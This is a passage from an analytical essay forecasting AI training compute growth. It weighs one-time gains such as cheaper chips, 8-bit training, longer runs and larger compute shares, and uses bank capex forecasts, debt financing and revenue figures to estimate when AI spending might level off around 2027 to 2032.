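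Other commenters on the post expect a larger gain. One thinks that Nvidia's margins will mostly disappear by 2030, making data centers with its chips 30% to 60% cheaper, so the same money would buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute. Another expects a fourfold gain. If a 75% margin fell to zero, a buyer could get four times as many chips for the same money, but the rest of the data center wouldn't get any cheaper.

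Some developers already avoid part of Nvidia's margin. Google designs its own chips, and Nesov thought in 2025 that it had already captured somewhat more than this gain. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's reported cloud bill that year was 42% of OpenAI's, although an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data center capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year.

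Cloud companies charge a margin too, and Anthropic has started to reduce its dependence on them. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease computing capacity in data centers that partners will run for it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic expects to save money in the long term, but the partners and chip suppliers will still need to make a profit.

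Lower margins could also leave chip companies with less money for research. If so, developers would gain a year or two of growth at the start of a plateau and lose some of it later.

### Shorter number formats

A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its compute on the same chips, which equals 2.1 years of growth once spending has levelled off. FLOP counts treat 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, so they overstate the benefit if the lower precision makes training less accurate.

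Developers have already used some of the gain from lower-precision arithmetic, but it is hard to tell how much because the leading American developers rarely publish the precision they train at. Among the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu studied, only MiniMax-M2 was trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Moving to 4 bits would bring a further gain if models can train well at that precision.

Changes in training methods can also reduce compute. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating text keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in ordinary training and well under that in reinforcement learning. A developer that shifts its final runs toward reinforcement learning could lose much of the compute it gained by using shorter numbers.

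### Longer training runs

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but a long run uses the algorithms, and usually the hardware, that were available when it started. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of *L* years must start *L* years earlier, and if hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* a year, the run's effective compute is proportional to

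*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. Epoch AI uses rates of 1.35x a year for price-performance and 3x a year for algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. These give *g* = 4.05 and a best length of 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) made an earlier version of the argument and put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

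Training time has recently grown 1.4x a year, which happens to equal the residual rate, so each further year of lengthening would raise compute as much as one year of growth in a plateau. It is unclear how many more years runs can keep lengthening. Nesov's calculation assumes runs of 3.5 months. Extending them to 8.6 months would raise compute as much as 2.7 years of plateau growth, and extending them to a full year would match 3.7 years.

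But frontier runs may already be longer than that. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, which implies runs of about seven and a half months at the end of 2026 and leaves only about five months' worth of gain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of a full year and projects that runs will reach it around 2029, which implies that they now last five or six months. Both dates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of August 2025 to September 2029 for the first and 2026 to 2036 for the second.

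The limit on training run length would rise in a plateau, because developers gain less by waiting for better technology when it improves slowly. If price-performance improved 1.4x a year and algorithmic progress fell to 1.5x a year, the best length would be about 16 months. Lengthening runs from 8.6 to 16 months would add another 1.9 years of growth.

### More of a lab's compute in the final run

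Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Raising this share to 50% would make them five times as large, equivalent to 4.8 years of growth after spending stops rising. If half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 were used for research for a year at 35% utilization, they would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP. A final training run using 10% of that would have twice the compute of Grok 4, and one using 50% would have ten times.

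Developers have some room to give training runs a larger share of their compute. OpenAI's research compute has grown faster than its largest runs, and Epoch AI concluded from this in 2025 that training runs could start growing quickly again. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this shift could keep labs' training compute growing 5x a year for one or two more years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. OpenAI's spending on compute was then growing about 2.2x a year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, its compute would grow about 3.1x a year. For its final runs to grow 5x a year, their share of research compute would have to rise 1.6x a year, from 10% to about 26% over two years.

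The main drawback of shifting research compute to final runs is that it leaves less for experiments. Companies at the frontier need experiments to find out which methods work, while followers can copy some of their findings. MiniMax's share for final runs falls from 23% to 12% when Denain and Wu leave out its video models, so it is only weak evidence that a higher share is practical. There is little evidence that a frontier developer could give half its research compute to final runs without slowing its own algorithmic progress.

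Labs could also move compute from serving users to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so moving all of it to research would at most double its research compute. Anthropic has less to move, since under a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Neither company could do this for long, because customers help pay for the chips. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

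More efficient inference would let a lab free compute for training without losing customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. If one lab's fleet became more efficient by the same proportion, it could serve the same number of requests with a little over half the raw compute. But demand has also grown very quickly.

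A very large run may need chips at several sites. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, including an estimated 470,000 at its largest campus, in Indiana. Using all of them for one run would have provided 2.5 times as much compute as that campus alone, but Anthropic would have had to stop its other work. Companies have already done this in part: Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

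Even within a single site, adding chips eventually stops helping. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run can't efficiently exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. That limit is 40 times the compute of Grok 4 but less than half of Nesov's projected 2028 run. Longer runs would ease the problem because they need fewer chips for the same total compute.

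### A larger share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI, the total was 20% to 30%. The frontier labs at Google and Meta probably used another 15%, so the five developers with the most compute had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses. In September, Epoch AI published new estimates for the five that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 40% to 50% of the 12 to 16 million then operating.

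The leaders can increase their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's stock, but not for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, reaching 36% after two years and 63% after four, and would pass 100% during the sixth.

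Developers could run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing power sooner. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. If the world's total stock also grew 2.5x a year and the top two developers kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would need all of it within three and a half years. The five largest developers already have nearly half the stock, so if theirs grew a third faster than the world's, they would have all of it in about three years.

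A lab's compute growth is the growth in the world's total compute multiplied by the growth in the lab's share of it. Once that share stops rising, the lab's compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. In the illustration, growth would fall from 4x a year to 3x without any company cutting its budget.

Unlike the other gains, gaining a larger share of the chip supply costs money. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. A lab with a flat budget can gain share only if other buyers cut back. A rising share would therefore help if total chip supply or industry-wide spending levelled off while the leading labs' revenue kept growing, but it would do little if the labs' own budgets stopped rising.

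Growth in the world's chip supply would at least slow gradually, because new chips add to the existing stock. Suppose sales have been growing 2.5x a year and spending then levels off, so sales grow only 1.4x a year. If no chips retire, the stock still grows about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third before settling toward 1.4x. The stock eventually becomes about twice as large as it would have been if its growth had dropped to 1.4x immediately, a gain equal to another two years of growth at that rate. Retiring old chips would reduce this gain.

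### Which gains can be combined

Independent gains multiply, so the years of growth they are worth can be added together. Cheaper chips and shorter number formats are independent of each other and of how a lab divides its compute. Longer runs, training across several sites and moving compute from experiments to the final run overlap. Doubling either a run's length or the number of chips it uses doubles its share of the year's research compute, so raising the final run's share from 10% to 50% already includes any gain from making it longer or spreading it across more sites.

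| Gain | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.3x (Nvidia's margin falls to 50%) | 2.5x (Nesov's upper limit) |
| Shorter number formats | None left | 2x |
| Larger share of research compute | 1.5x (from 10% to 15%) | 5x (from 10% to 50%) |
| Combined gain | 2x | 25x |
| Years of growth at 1.4x | 2 | 9.6 |

The cautious case seems closer to what a leading developer could expect. The generous case requires Nvidia to give up an implausibly high margin and a frontier lab to give up nearly half its experiments. It also assumes that every gain will still be fully available when the plateau begins, although several are already partly used.

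### Gains that arrive before the plateau

The timing of a one-time gain matters as much as its size. Suppose a 2.5-fold gain arrives over the last two years before a plateau. It multiplies annual growth by 1.58 in those years, so growth rises from 3.3x to 5.2x a year, then falls to 1.4x when the plateau begins. If the same gain is spread evenly over the first ten years of the plateau, growth falls from 3.3x to 1.53x a year, then to 1.4x after the ten years. Compute ends up at the same level either way, but growth slows much more sharply in the first case, as Nesov noted about cheaper chips.

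Developers will probably use most of these gains before spending stops rising, because they are competing now and have little reason to hold back cheaper chips, 8-bit training or spare capacity. Longer training runs already contribute to the growth in compute. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x even while budgets kept rising, unless developers added chips faster.

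Two one-time gains could still increase training compute after spending stops rising. Nvidia can keep its margins high while customers compete for scarce chips, but it might have to cut prices if demand stopped growing, which would let developers buy more compute for the same money. Developers could also train models for much longer than nine months, which makes sense only when hardware and algorithms improve more slowly.

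### The risk of counting a gain twice

Nesov is wary of adding one-time gains to the hardware trend. Much of Moore's law probably came from such improvements, and people notice different ones at different times. The 1.41x trend for Nvidia's chips, for example, already includes the jump from Tensor Cores and 16-bit hardware, and would be about 1.24x without it. A forecaster can start from 1.24x and add future jumps, or start from 1.41x and assume the trend already includes them, but adding jumps to the 1.41x trend would count the same progress twice.

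Double-counting is mostly a problem for shorter number formats and cheaper chips, since both show up in price-performance. Multiplying ten years of growth at 1.4x a year by generous estimates of these two gains, 5x in total, would give a 145-fold improvement in compute per dollar, or about 1.64x a year. That is well above any of the long-run estimates. Longer runs and a larger share for the final run don't affect price-performance, so they can be added to the 1.4x trend without double-counting.

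## When spending might stop rising

Most current forecasts put the end of rapid growth in AI spending between 2027 and 2032. The date depends most on how much money AI earns. Forecasters have underestimated AI spending several times.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months, or almost 11x a year. Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments would soon become unaffordable at this pace. The trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, Carey estimated, depending on how much anyone would spend and how quickly compute got cheaper.

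Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They calculated that if the old trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than US GDP by 2026. They estimated that falling chip prices would extend the trend by only a few months, and shortages might push prices up instead.

By then the trend had ended. A forum post from early 2021, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest experiments had doubled less than once in almost three years. At the old rate it would have doubled about ten times.

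Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that training compute couldn't keep growing 11x a year. But growth slowed to 4x to 5x a year, which is still very fast, long before the cost of a training run came near a national budget. Even GPT-4, several years later, cost only about $40 million to train.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a more specific forecast in 2020. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. The $1 billion estimate has held up well. Grok 4 needed about 400 million H100-hours, which would cost $0.6 to $1.2 billion at rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

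Cotra's growth rate now looks too low. Her ceiling of 1% of US GDP is currently about $320 billion. At her rate, the cost of the largest training run would take about 17 years to grow from $1 billion to that ceiling. Training costs have grown faster, by 2.4x to 3.5x a year, and at those rates a run would reach the ceiling in five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032.

### Estimates made since 2025

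Nesov first expected budgets to stop rising between 2027 and 2029, because a $140 billion training system was about as much as a company could afford without a commercial breakthrough. In a later version of this forecast, growth slows after 2026 if nobody has a 5-gigawatt training system in 2028, and slows again after 2028 to 2030, when funding for training mostly stops growing. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* moves the first slowdown to 2028 or later and the second to 2032 or later.

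Redwood Research expects a slowdown by about 2029. Epoch AI calculates that the leading labs' compute could keep growing faster than the world's total for only about five years, which suggests a similar timeline.

These dates are close together, but they don't all refer to a spending plateau. A lab's budget can keep growing after its share of the world's chips stops rising. In Nesov's first stage, power and construction limit the largest systems while money is still available. Only the second stage is the kind of plateau that matters for the residual rate.

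### What banks expect in 2027 and 2028

Banks mostly expect another year of rapid growth in capex, followed by a sharp slowdown in 2028.

Morgan Stanley expects data-center capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to grow about 60% in 2027 but only 12% in 2028, according to 李 in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*. The bank blames the slowdown on shortages of chips, land, power and labor. It also thinks these companies have already started building much of what they will need until 2029, which leaves less construction to bring forward.

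According to *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), JPMorgan expects AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and quarterly spending to be almost flat by early 2028. The bank also forecasts that new data centers will cost a total of $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as the 2027 capex forecast, which implies almost no growth after 2027, though both numbers are rounded and may not cover exactly the same costs. JPMorgan thinks the bond market is close to its limit, so it expects the industry to need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from companies' own cash flow.

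UBS had the lowest forecast for hyperscaler spending, with growth of 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni, 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Goldman Sachs expects five US companies to spend 54% more in 2027 than in 2026, and warns that financing needs and infrastructure limits could slow growth after that (新浪财经, 2026). In October, Morgan Stanley published a second set of figures that includes leased data centers, which companies don't report as capex (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion*). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the analyst consensus, and Telecompaper reports TrendForce's forecast.

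| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | $673 billion | $841 billion | $892 billion |
| Analyst consensus | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, September | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | not given |
| Morgan Stanley, September | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $917 billion | $1.47 trillion | $1.64 trillion |
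| TrendForce, October | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | not given |
| Morgan Stanley, October | Hyperscalers and AI cloud companies, with leases | $980 billion | $1.58 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| JPMorgan, November | AI capex as a whole | a little over half of 2027 | $1.4 trillion | almost flat by early in the year |

The forecasts cover different groups of companies, so their growth rates are directly comparable but their totals aren't. None has capex growing more than 14% in 2028. UBS's 6% would be close to a plateau after inflation of 2% to 3%. Capital Economics, a research firm, reportedly expects AI investment to fall by about 10% that year.

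In the baseline forecast of Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, published earlier in 2026, spending levels off about three years later than JPMorgan expects. It rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.64 trillion in 2031, with annual growth falling from 32% in 2027 to 14% in 2029 and 4% in 2031.

Analysts have a poor record of forecasting capex growth. Goldman Sachs found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, they expected capex to grow about 20% during the year, and it grew more than 50% both times. They then expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026. Vanguard's figures show growth of 87% for 2026 as a whole.

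Forecasts for 2027 have risen too. In July, Morgan Stanley expected five companies, including SpaceX, to spend about $1.2 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026). By September, it expected $1.47 trillion from just four of them. Analysts have repeatedly predicted slowdowns that didn't arrive, so a forecast of one in 2028 deserves some suspicion.

Higher spending forecasts don't always mean more compute, however. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion mostly because memory had become more expensive, and it didn't change what it planned to build.

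Flat capex also wouldn't immediately stop the largest training budgets from rising. Data centers take years to build, and JPMorgan notes that much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. A leading lab could also rent a larger share of the capacity others build.

### Operating cash flow

The simplest ceiling on capex is the cash a company's business brings in. Morgan Stanley expects operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to rise from $739 billion in 2026 to $1.23 trillion in 2028, or 1.29x a year. If these companies could spend only this cash, their capex could grow no faster than 1.29x a year in the long run. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, the compute they buy could then grow at most about 1.8x a year.

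But they have already passed this ceiling. Their forecast capex is 124% of operating cash flow in 2026 and 133% in 2028. Morgan Stanley nevertheless expects their need for new debt to fall from $238 billion to $90 billion over the same period. In 2028, capex would exceed cash flow by about $410 billion, so the debt forecast can hold only if savings, leases or outside partners cover most of the difference.

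Spending can therefore rise past this ceiling, but only if companies can persuade lenders and investors, who may ask for evidence that earlier spending has paid off.

### Borrowing

In August, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more in high-grade bonds, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). JPMorgan now expects high-grade borrowing for AI to rise from $368 billion in 2026 to $450 billion in 2027. If hyperscalers did all of this borrowing and increased it by 22% a year after that, they would use up the $1.7 trillion around the end of 2029. They could borrow more if their profits grew, so the limit could come later.

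Demand for these bonds weakened in 2026. Masoni reports that investors offered to buy almost five times the amount for sale in February but less than twice the amount in July. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that in June and July, investors had to absorb about $75 billion of additional bonds and some hyperscalers' borrowing costs rose by about 0.15 percentage points relative to government debt. On $450 billion of debt, that increase adds less than $700 million a year in interest, too little to stop anyone from building.

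Weaker companies will probably reach a limit first. Morgan Stanley modeled how more borrowing would affect the ratio of earnings to interest payments. The ratio would fall from 31 to 12 for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and from 4 to 1.8 for Oracle and SpaceX. Oracle has already had its credit rating cut, and its bonds trade almost like junk debt. Oracle's finances matter for frontier AI because it owns the chips at OpenAI's Abilene site.

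Estimates of what companies can afford to spend have been nearly as unreliable as forecasts of what they will spend. In June, Goldman Sachs estimated an upper limit of $1.4 trillion for hyperscalers' capex in 2027, based on their cash flow and the capacity of the high-grade bond market (龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). Three months later, Morgan Stanley forecast that four companies would spend more than that.

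### Share of GDP

Another approach compares AI with earlier investment booms. Goldman Sachs expects US spending on AI to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, according to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026). Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at about 2% to 5% of GDP.

This range is too wide to give a useful date. AI spending would pass the low end in 2027. If it grew 50% a year from its 2026 level, it would pass the high end around 2029, at roughly $1.6 trillion a year in the United States alone. On Goldman Sachs' own forecast, it wouldn't reach the high end for many years.

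History also doesn't explain why investment should stop at 5%. Investment in railways and cars stopped rising when further building was no longer profitable. A larger share could be profitable for AI if it could do much of the work people now do, but spending might peak well below 5% if AI disappointed customers.

### The debt behind Anthropic's data centers

AI labs have much less cash than hyperscalers, so they depend more on outside finance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied how lenders came to finance Anthropic's plans with nearly $50 billion of debt, though the company had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025. They provided about $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data center sites.

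Anthropic didn't borrow the money for the chips itself. The deal works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

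Broadcom promises to absorb losses rather than providing money upfront, and in return it sells more chips. Google makes a similar promise for the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them from their developers and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Google also received the right to acquire shares in the developer.

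The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of debt with Broadcom's guarantee and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it. The guaranteed lenders also get their money back first, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the 2.75-point difference. The whole difference would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Anthropic could probably have afforded that, but without the guarantee it might not have found enough lenders willing to take the risk.

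Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This conclusion is well supported for 2026 and 2027, because lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. It is less well supported for a buildout ten times as large.

Broadcom and its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI labs through 2028. At the Anthropic deal's cost per gigawatt, chips for 20 gigawatts would require almost $700 billion of debt, and buildings another $200 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as before, its possible losses would approach $600 billion, shrinking as the labs made their payments.

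A supplier's guarantee is least reliable when lenders need it most. If demand for AI fell sharply, a lab might stop paying just as used chips lost their value and Broadcom's sales declined. Supplier guarantees can therefore delay a plateau in spending while lenders are confident, but they would make it harder to keep borrowing after a bad year.

### How much revenue a compute budget needs

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and earned $11.6 billion, so compute took 48% of its revenue. If a lab spends the same share, then

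revenue needed = yearly compute budget ÷ 0.48

The budget depends on whether the lab buys its chips outright or pays for them over time. The 2028 training system in *Slowdown After 2028* includes $140 billion of computing hardware and $60 billion of buildings and power. A lab that buys a system like this every two years spends $100 billion a year. If it instead pays for the hardware over five years at 5.75% interest and the buildings and power over ten years at 7.75%, roughly the terms of the Anthropic deals, it spends about $42 billion a year, plus electricity.

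Few suppliers will lease at cost, though. Morgan Stanley estimates that a cloud company earns about $23 billion a year from renting out one gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips. At that price, Nesov's 5-gigawatt system would cost $115 billion a year.

Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The last two columns show when that revenue would reach the level needed for each budget under two growth assumptions.

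| Yearly compute budget | What it pays for | Revenue needed | If revenue grows 2x a year | If revenue grows 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 billion | Leasing the 2028 system at cost | $87 billion | 2027 | 2027 |
| $100 billion | Buying a system of that size every two years | $207 billion | 2028 | 2030 |
| $115 billion | Renting the 2028 system at market prices | $238 billion | 2028 | 2030 |
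| $385 billion | Buying a $770 billion system over two years | $797 billion | 2030 | 2033 |

Each row assumes that the system is all the compute the lab has. In practice, a lab also needs chips to serve customers while it trains, so the required revenue would be higher.

Both growth rates are far below Anthropic's recent pace, since its revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. If revenue only doubled each year, one company could pay for the $770 billion system that Nesov thought implausible in 2030, the year the old trend in system costs would reach that amount. But it would need about $800 billion of yearly revenue, more than any company had in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects all companies together to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, basing that estimate on how quickly they adopted cloud computing.

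Money from investors can let a lab spend more than its revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. This funding lets OpenAI build larger systems sooner, and it makes the company's budget depend heavily on investors expecting further growth.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the five largest hyperscalers must earn about $300 billion a year from AI to break even on their spending. Anthropic and OpenAI's most recent figures add up to about $72 billion in annualized revenue, roughly a quarter of that amount, although hyperscalers also earn money from AI in other ways.

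Breaking even may not satisfy shareholders. In January, when analysts expected capex to average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, Goldman Sachs calculated that companies would need more than $1 trillion in annual profit to keep returns at their usual level. Analysts expected profit of $450 billion for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Capex has since risen well above $500 billion. Companies could keep spending for years if investors accept lower returns, or cut back quickly if they don't.

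### Why growing revenue moves the date

If the most that a developer can afford is fixed, rising costs soon catch up with it. If that limit grows along with revenue, they catch up more slowly. Suppose a developer can afford *H* times its current budget, its budget grows by a factor of *g* a year, and its revenue grows by a factor of *r*. It reaches the limit after

years = ln *H* ÷ ln(*g* ÷ *r*)

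Take a developer that could afford ten times its current budget, with training system costs growing 2.35x a year as in Nesov's calculation:

| Yearly growth in revenue | Years until the limit | Yearly growth in compute afterward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7 | 1.4x |
| 1.5x | 5.1 | 2.1x |
| 2x | 14 | 2.8x |

If revenue grew faster than 2.35x a year, the developer would never reach the limit. The last column matters as much as the date because a developer at its limit can still increase its budget as fast as its revenue grows. Compute growth falls to the residual rate only when revenue stops growing too. Forecasters who agree about today's budgets can disagree by a decade about when the plateau will begin if they expect different revenue growth.

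### When more training stops paying

A developer might also stop raising its budget, even if it could afford a larger model, because that model wouldn't earn back its cost. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that chooses its model's size and amount of training data to maximize profit. A better model attracts more customers and commands a higher price, but a larger one costs more to train and run.

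The result depends on how quickly customers become less willing to pay for further improvements. If the price they would pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the best training budget grows roughly in proportion to the compute that a dollar buys. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, the budget would grow about 1.4x a year, so training compute would grow about 2x. Actual budgets have grown faster. Hao and Merrill find that recent spending makes sense in their model only if the price rises almost in proportion to quality.

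A shortage of data would change the result much more. If the amount of data were fixed, the company would need no extra compute, so its most profitable budget would shrink about 29% a year as hardware got cheaper. Its training compute would stay flat instead of growing at the residual rate. Better data or new training methods could relax this limit. The model also assumes a monopoly, and developers that compete for customers may spend more than the most profitable amount to avoid falling behind.

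## Gradual or abrupt slowdown

AI spending could stop rising in three ways. Growth could taper over several years or stop in a single year, or spending could fall and later recover. For 2028, Morgan Stanley expects a taper, JPMorgan expects something close to a stop, and Capital Economics expects a fall.

### Lead times and investing in steps

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI made the main case for a gradual slowdown. If investors were sure that more compute would pay off, they could try to scale it up a thousandfold at once. The economic model GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Edelman and Ho consider dubious. In practice, the returns are very uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times larger would cost around $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,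 tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

Investors are more likely to scale up in steps of perhaps ten times, then see how much money each step earns before paying for the next. How long they wait depends on the lead time, which here runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it. Larger steps have longer lead times because they require more construction:

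| What the next step requires | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

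Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The estimated delay is longer than the two years or so expected from adding a year for each tenfold increase, because delays accumulate from one increase to the next.

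Even on the delayed path, OpenAI's compute spending would grow 67-fold over ten years, or about 1.5x a year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, its computing power would still grow about 2.1x a year.

Edelman and Ho are unsure how large the effect is. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for deployment. Builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Governments could pay to speed up construction, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Edelman and Ho think it's plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months instead of eight, though their main estimate is a full year. They still expect a slowdown, which could be worse than they predict if they have missed a bottleneck, such as the time needed to train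 construction workers.

The evidence since 2025 has mostly gone against them. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2x in their calculation. SpaceX sells large amounts of compute with a lead time of three to five months, according to SemiAnalysis, and charges $30 to $50 million a year per megawatt. SemiAnalysis calculates that this repays the capital cost in less than a year. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would take 9 to 15 months. Either way, investors learn quickly whether a data center was worth building. But SpaceX is unusually fast, its prices reflect a shortage, and a new chip factory still takes years to build.

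### Installed chips after spending stops

The earlier example of a slowdown in the world's chip stock assumed that no chips retire. Suppose instead that owners keep each chip for five years, spending on chips has been growing 1.7x a year, and price-performance improves 1.4x a year. The compute they buy each year and their total installed compute both grow 1.7 × 1.4 = 2.38x a year. Then spending stops rising. The table sets the compute bought in the last year of spending growth to 1.

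| Years after the last increase | Compute bought | Compute retired | Installed compute | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.70 | 2.38x |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 3.07 | 1.80x |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 4.96 | 1.61x |
| 3 | 2.74 | 0.18 | 7.52 | 1.52x |
| 4 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 10.95 | 1.45x |
| 5 | 5.38 | 1.00 | 15.32 | 1.40x |

Growth in installed compute slows gradually because the chips that retire in the first few years date from when purchases were much smaller. In year 1, retired chips make up less than 2% of the stock, while new chips nearly double it. By year 5, owners are retiring chips from the last year of the boom, and growth settles at the residual rate of 1.4x a year. The stock is then about 1.7 times as large as it would have been if growth had dropped to that rate immediately, a difference of about a year and a half of growth.

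Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs could slow abruptly while the world's total compute is still growing quickly. If a developer builds each training system from new chips on a flat budget, growth from one system to the next drops at once from 2.38x a year to 1.4x. The developer could soften the drop by training on old and new chips together, but this would take the old ones away from experiments or customers.

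### Why spending could fall

A race between companies can push investment above the level that revenue will support. *The AI investment race*, a 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each company invests partly to get ahead of the others, so together they invest too much. Investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in the baseline, and about three times when demand responds less to lower prices.

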